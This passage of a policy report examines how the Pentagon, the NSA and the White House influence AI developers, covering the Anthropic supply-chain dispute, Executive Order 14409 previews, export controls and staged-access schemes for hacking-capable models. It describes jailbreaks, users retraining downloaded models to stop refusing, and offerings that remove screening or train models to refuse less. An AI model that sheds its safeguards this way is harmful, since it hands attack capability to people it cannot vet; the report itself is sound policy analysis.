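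The ratio gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure the military's share of AI research, because the two sums measure different things. A ceiling is the most the government may pay under a contract, and actual payments can be much lower. The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts run for two years, and spreading all four ceilings over two years would double the ratio to about 1,800. The $725 billion is for buildings, chips and other equipment, some of which will serve advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud customers. Only Google, through its parent Alphabet, is on both lists, although OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from the big technology firms.

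Comparing a company's Pentagon contracts with its sales helps show how much it needs the Pentagon's money. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a policy brief for Congress, that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, an annual estimate based on current sales, passed $47 billion in May 2026. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.2% of that revenue.

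The Pentagon also has its own AI budget, whose size depends on what counts as AI. It requested $1.8 billion for artificial intelligence in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and buying airframes does little to advance AI research. Even the larger figure is less than 2% of the $725 billion that the four technology firms planned to invest. The Pentagon could afford much more, since its whole research and testing request for fiscal 2027 is nearly half of the firms' total.

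### A customer more than an originator

Most of the Pentagon's recent AI announcements have been about adopting commercial products. Its GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. The platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Staff can use the two new services for sensitive but unclassified work, much of which is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. OpenAI does not train its models on the data that military users enter, so that data does not shape its next model.

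The Pentagon has also arranged to run commercial AI on its classified networks. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies, including xAI and Google, but Lee and Ramsden's *One Government, Two Voices* puts the total at seven. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection among the later suppliers. Anthropic is not among them. With this many suppliers, the Pentagon can drop one without losing access to advanced AI.

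The military still initiates some research. It supplied nearly half of the federal money for university computer science in the figures above, and in 2018 DARPA announced $2 billion for new AI programmes. But even DARPA now builds on commercial models. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, the competing teams' systems used models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find and fix software flaws. Those companies would almost certainly have built much the same general-purpose models without the Pentagon's 2025 contracts.

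China's armed forces also seem to be mainly customers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from procurement records that they were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI (*Harnessed Lightning*, 2021). Alibaba alone promised in 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund.

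The bigger difference is probably how easily a company can refuse. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" pushes companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly fought the defence ministry over how the ministry may use a model. Outsiders can't tell how often officials use these powers, so the Chinese military may have more influence than its spending suggests.

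### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American companies are freer to refuse military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon found other suppliers and did not punish Google, but the government reacted very differently when Anthropic refused a demand in 2026.

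In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and that from March 2025 the Pentagon had a version made for national security work. The terms for this version were looser than the public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce these limits.

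In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to accept "all lawful uses" to join GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company's model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

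The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander would understandably find that unworkable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, similarly argues that uncertainty arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

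This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but the government went much further. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

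Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

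The designation threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a $200 million contract did, because it could drive away other customers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

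| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on national security computer systems | Section 4713, on federal supply-chain security |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism and gave it no chance to respond first | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design |
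| Effect | Ends this designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' Pentagon work |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 also covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority took to include arranging or controlling the product, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reading, the company's motives do not matter. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling and accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions".

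The judges also emphasised different facts about how Claude works. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation, but Lin found no evidence for this. Once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down. The Washington majority was more concerned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivering it. The two points are compatible, since Anthropic still decides how the next version behaves. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden problem.

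The government's conduct also weakens its claim that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Officials later sought access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for finding software flaws, while government lawyers were defending the designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) called this "an awkward needle to thread". The simplest explanation is that officials wanted Claude without the two restrictions and used the designation as pressure, but the Washington majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

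The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling could extend a law about hostile foreign actors to any government contractor. The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

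Neither side has given way. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, and that its terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The limits he described are much broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account, so the two sides seem to disagree about what Anthropic is refusing.

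### How far a buyer can steer a developer

The Pentagon persuaded Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions through ordinary negotiation, but threats did not remove the last two. The company could afford to hold out. Business Today reports that in October 2026 Anthropic agreed a new discount deal with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, and that around 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude, by the company's count. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. A smaller company with the same principles might not have survived the designation. The government also has powers that ordinary customers lack, such as the export controls that briefly took two Anthropic models off the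 market in June 2026.

Other developers gave the Pentagon more of what it wanted. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI accepted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted the clause, but at that stage it offered the ordinary ChatGPT with its usual safeguards, so the model could still refuse some requests. Some OpenAI employees wanted the company to take part so that xAI would not gain an advantage. Such competition gives the Pentagon more influence than its spending alone would.

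In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two seem very similar to the restrictions the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic.

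The contract language that OpenAI published in February allowed the Pentagon to use its model for all lawful purposes. It prohibited the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. This limit gives OpenAI little say, because the Pentagon can change its own policy. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

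The Pentagon seems to have wanted changes to OpenAI's model as well. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a version of the technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which published the article, obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit in which it had asked only for final contracts. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

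OpenAI accepts that the Pentagon proposed the wording but denies agreeing to it. The proposed wording goes further than "all lawful uses", which limits what a supplier can forbid in a contract but still allows the model to refuse requests. Training a model to refuse less would remove that check too. The public documents do not specify which kinds of request the Pentagon had in mind.

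## The case for security agencies as first testers and controllers

The Pentagon's disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI were about how the armed forces may use models they have bought. The Trump administration also wants security agencies to examine the most capable models before anyone else outside the developer, and to help decide who gets them next. The case for early testing is stronger than the case for control over access.

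### The argument, one premise at a time

Supporters point out that an intelligence service has secret information about which foreign hackers are active, what methods they use and where its own government's networks are weak. It cannot safely share most of this with a private tester. The NSA can therefore check whether a new model could break into a particular military system, while an outside laboratory can only check whether the model is good at hacking in general. This is a good reason to let the agency test first, but a weaker reason to let it decide who else gets the model. Counter-intelligence officers may know that a foreign service has infiltrated a company on the list of recipients, but they can pass on a warning without making that decision themselves.

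Agencies also have secure buildings and staff who have passed background checks, which help because an unreleased model is worth stealing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump called for more high-security computing centres and a test range for AI, and told agencies to offer companies help with vetting staff and protecting data centres. This security makes testing safer, but it doesn't qualify anyone to choose who receives a model. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could give attackers a new target.

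Testing is only useful if someone can fix the problems it finds, and governments have powers that private testers lack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body, can order federal agencies to secure their systems. In the Atlantic Council's collection of expert reactions, *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Tess deBlanc-Knowles calls the chance to strengthen defences before a release a significant strategic advantage. But in the same collection, Raul Brens points out that the US government took about two months to organise a response to Anthropic's Mythos model, and he asks whether a 30-day preview is long enough. CISA has also shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*.

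The government's power to fix vulnerabilities also gives it some claim to a say in who gets access to a model, because the owners of vulnerable systems need the model before attackers have it. But CISA, rather than the NSA, holds much of the power to protect civilian systems.

The best argument for giving security agencies control is democratic accountability. In the June memorandum, Trump attributed public trust in the armed forces to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Voters can remove a president who handles a dangerous capability badly, but not a chief executive who does, so a company should not decide alone which banks, hospitals or countries get a powerful hacking tool. This seems right about companies, but it supports control by any part of an elected government, including a civilian regulator. Voters can also judge a regulator's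 decisions more easily if it does not make them in secret.

Supporters also argue that rivals will not wait. Trump wrote that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Kit Conklin, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, prefers a voluntary review to licensing because it lets the United States address risks without losing the race to Beijing. China's own regulator, however, requires developers to pass a safety and political review before they release a model, according to Matt Petit in the same collection. Competition is a reason for agencies to get new models early and test them quickly. It is a weaker reason to keep a model from others, since American hospitals and companies also need defences against a rival that is close behind.

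Only part of this case applies to human enhancement. The modafinil trials show that an air force can test whether a stimulant helps a tired pilot. But secret knowledge of foreign threats does not help judge a drug's long-term side effects, and soldiers may find it hard to refuse when a superior asks for volunteers. Medicines regulators already decide which drugs can go on sale, and running a trial gives an army no authority over that decision. The argument about rivals does apply, and is close to Geoffrey Ling's reason for wanting DARPA to invent such technologies first. However, there is little public evidence of secret enhancement programmes abroad.

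### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 puts much of this argument into practice for AI models that are good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the system, in consultation with several other offices.

They first had to design a classified set of tests of a model's cyber skills and choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA, the NSA director decides whether a model qualifies.

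A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but it cannot opt out of the label. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that officials may not tell the company how its model performed, because they only have to share their assessments "as appropriate". But the label does not create a legal duty, and the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test a model that is not yet on sale.

The preview of up to 30 days comes before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public release. The order gives officials no power to extend the preview or block a release, and it does not specify what they should do if they find something alarming.

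The developer and the government also choose together which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get covered models. The order does not specify who decides if the company and the government disagree about a partner. Safa Shahwan Edwards of the Atlantic Council argues that some of the intended beneficiaries may also lack the staff to use a model they receive.

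The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House has since launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, according to The Next Web. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Section 3(c) addresses fears of mandatory licensing. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, had suggested an approval process like the one for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The clause only rules out reading "this section" as authority for a licensing requirement, so the government can still use its powers under other laws. Some commentators describe the clause too broadly, as a ban on mandatory licensing.

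The White House presented the scheme as a way for companies to share models voluntarily so that the government could protect critical infrastructure. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026), it wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

### What the agencies want for themselves

Trump signed the national security memorandum three days after the order. The memorandum treats security agencies mainly as users of AI and directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can switch off a system they depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. If a company repeatedly acts against these policies, agencies should end its contracts as far as the law allows, though waivers of up to a year are possible.

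The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following these rules, so the agencies largely police themselves. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

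In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference audience that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the models the agency already uses or say whether any developer had shown it an unreleased one. It is unclear what kind of access he meant, and the order is unclear on this too.

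Kosiba's wish goes well beyond the order, which covers only models above the threshold. It also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants to use a model may welcome capabilities that should worry it as a tester.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished on time, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed invited companies the next day. They had no plans to publish the document, and it was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

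Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but said that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Reviewers would have to keep models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the reviews, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to public release.

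A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, adds that officials did not let people at the August briefing scan or photograph the text, so companies are working largely from memory. The framework has no process for telling the public about incidents a model causes before release. One source said the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

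The framework excludes open-weight models, so its review does not cover the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. An American open-weight model is private until its developer uploads it, so the government could ask for a preview as it does for other models. The exclusion makes sense for models that are already public, because a preview can no longer contain them, and for Chinese models, because their developers would have little reason to volunteer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy says the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese open models.

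### Who takes part

As of early December 2026, there is no public list of the companies that have given models to the government under the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the August briefing. Nvidia staff were there too, but attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that uninvited companies may stay out because they know too little about the scheme.

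Two other arrangements have similar aims, and news reports about them can make participation in the framework seem better documented than it is.

| Arrangement | Who checks the models | Companies known to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A civilian unit of the Commerce Department | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | None officially named |
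| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The companies themselves, with outside auditors | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic |

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was pressing Meta to join the companies that submit models for review. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House's AI framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, CAISI's partners are the most likely participants, but this is only an inference.

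Six companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September, promising to adopt internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Neither the accord nor these deadlines give the NSA access to a model before its release.

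### Eighteen days of export controls

The government showed in June that it could control access without the framework. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but for general use. On 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

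The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence without the government first issuing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also affected foreigners in American offices. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But an online service cannot easily establish every user's nationality, and Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers.

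Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a disagreement over a "jailbreak" (a way round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. The department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to particular trusted partners, then withdrew the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" (roughly, the chance of the models reaching the wrong people) in a post quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

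The episode gives mixed support to the claim that governments can act on what they find. Officials acted within three days of Fable 5's launch, much faster than they had organised a response to Mythos. But their method cut off American customers along with foreign ones, and Defense One reports that parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

OpenAI soon changed its own plans. On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these events amount to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor much the same. Developers can notice what happened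 to a competitor without receiving a written threat, and a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

In the government's defence, any state needs some way to stop a dangerous release, and emergency powers with voluntary review are a lighter burden than a licence for every model. The critics accept some of this. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process.

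The controls also do not prove that officials punish companies for refusing a preview. There is no public evidence that Anthropic refused one, and the framework was not finished until August. But even if the law allows developers to refuse, it is hard to turn down a request from a government that has forced two models off the market without publishing its reasons.

### Secret criteria and excluded allies

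The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders cannot learn the criteria, who the trusted partners are or even which companies the government invited. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council adds that hospitals, utilities and local governments will have to act on assessments they cannot check. The secrecy has reached civilian testing too. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. The news prompted a letter from Senator Budd, a Republican (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

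There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a published hacking test would show attackers which weaknesses worry the government, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish its definition of a covered model, its procedure and its rules for choosing partners without revealing the test questions. RUSI points out that the European Union's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under published articles of the AI Act.

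Secrecy matters more for controlling access to models than for testing them, because early access is valuable. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a new model to one political party before an election and denies it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but an unpublished framework would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

Foreign governments have a different complaint, that they cannot count on access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any of them can become trusted partners, and the June controls cut off users in allied countries overnight. RUSI expects such shocks to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on Chinese open ones. Even if a government's first duty is to protect its own networks, and nothing in the order prevents officials and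 a developer from choosing an ally as a partner, a British hospital or a German bank cannot plan its defences around access that Washington may withdraw overnight.

### An agency that also breaks into networks

The NSA protects US military and intelligence systems from hackers and breaks into foreign systems to collect intelligence. These jobs conflict when the agency finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. If it tells the maker, everyone who uses the software becomes safer, including America's adversaries. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to get into adversaries' networks, but Americans who run the same software remain exposed.

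Mythos is useful for both defence and offence. Defense One reports that current and former officials told the New York Times the NSA was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A month alone with an unreleased model could therefore give the NSA's hackers a lead over the people who defend ordinary software. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council expects the preview to give the United States an intelligence advantage in both offence and defence over time. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the choice of an intelligence agency for this role.

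The conflict is a bigger problem if the NSA also helps choose the partners. It would then have a reason to keep a model away from a software maker whose products it was exploiting. There is no public evidence that it has done this.

Supporters can reply that skilled attackers make good testers, and that separating the two jobs would leave defenders knowing less. Britain kept the jobs together when it put its National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The US government also has a procedure for these conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies, including civilian ones, decide whether to disclose a flaw. But in 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive divisions in 2016, and created a cybersecurity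 directorate in 2019.

It is unclear how the disclosure procedure would treat flaws that the NSA finds with a model shared by a developer. The procedure's charter, which the White House published in 2017, allows agreements with outside partners to restrict disclosure, and developers share their models under nondisclosure terms. Executive Order 14409 provides for limits on how the government uses a model during the preview. If the framework bars the NSA from using a preview to look for ways into foreign networks, much of the objection to the agency's role as a tester disappears, but only people who have seen the framework know whether it contains that ban.

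## The case for access controlled by the developer

Supporters of developer control want the company that builds a dangerous capability to release it in stages, first to vetted users and later, if nothing goes wrong, to everyone else. The company knows its own system best. Unlike the NSA, it doesn't have the job of breaking into foreign networks, and it can restrict a model without waiting for a law or a government preview.

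### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released two larger versions over the following months and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it had generated.

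OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This seemed to support critics who had accused OpenAI from the start of exaggerating the danger to get attention, but it could also mean that the caution had worked. OpenAI was also losing control of the timing, because in August two graduate students had announced their own copy of the full model.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and could not take back any version once it was public. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, described an alternative he called "structured access" in a 2022 paper. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets people use it remotely. Shevlane wanted developers to block dangerous uses while allowing safe ones, and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by altering or copying the model.

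When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through the developer's system, so the developer can check who is asking, screen or refuse the request, log it, and close the accounts of criminals. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can update the safeguards for everybody at once. People who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer will probably never know.

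Hosting also has drawbacks for honest users. A bank that uses a hosted model to look for flaws in its software has to let the model read that software, and it loses the tool if the developer closes its account.

Developer control applies only partly to human enhancement. A drug company cannot take back a pill that someone has swallowed, but an implant maker can keep control of the device's software and repairs. Patients then depend on the company staying in business. When Second Sight, a Californian company, ran into financial trouble around 2020, it left more than 350 blind people with retinal implants that it no longer properly supported.

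### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can repair their software before attackers get a similar model. Most of the founding partners that Anthropic (2026) named in April were very large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, was an exception.

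About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

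Partners received Mythos before Anthropic had built safeguards it considered strong enough for the public, so the main protection was the choice of partners. Other security professionals could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which lifts certain safeguards on Anthropic's public models.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from May, reports that partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. But the total of 10,000 comes from Anthropic and its partners, and the update does not give the number of those flaws that the partners had fixed.

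Much more detail is publicly available about Anthropic's own scan of open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Alan Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the public counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
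| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

These counts include flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos. The true number of patches may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check the findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws, or about 17%, and judged 94% of those reviewed to be real, though "real" includes flaws already reported by others and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports, or 63%, straight to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

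Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had patches, so the average probably leaves out the slowest repairs. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies using Claude Security, a product based on one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

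The main shortage seems to be of people who can check and fix flaws. Giving Mythos to more organisations would help those that can repair their own software, but it could also lengthen the queue of flaws waiting for volunteers. Restricting the model is only useful if people use the extra time to fix flaws. In November, nearly 4,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch, and an attacker with a similar model could find many of them independently.

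In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual findings. In an earlier version of the figures, Anthropic counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers classed 51.3% that way. If the partners also relied on Claude's ratings, their total of 10,000 serious flaws could be much too high. Garrity still considers AI tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws.

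### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's access scheme, which began in February 2026, admits more people than Anthropic's but gives most of them less access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a careful programmer or from a thief who has stolen the code. OpenAI can't tell which from the wording alone, so it also checks the person making the request.

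Individual applicants go through an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid account and a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. OpenAI considers the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Successful applicants may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not share their access with customers.

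The scheme, now part of a programme called Daybreak, has two levels, each relaxing a different safeguard. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and also runs separate systems that screen what users ask. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explained that Daybreak Blue removes the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's main model, but keeps the trained refusals. Daybreak Red, which is for approved organisations, adds models trained to refuse less.

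In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of attacks, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests and the Blue version with 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model in Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. Most vetted users therefore get little extra help with the most dangerous techniques, though they may get much more with ordinary defensive work.

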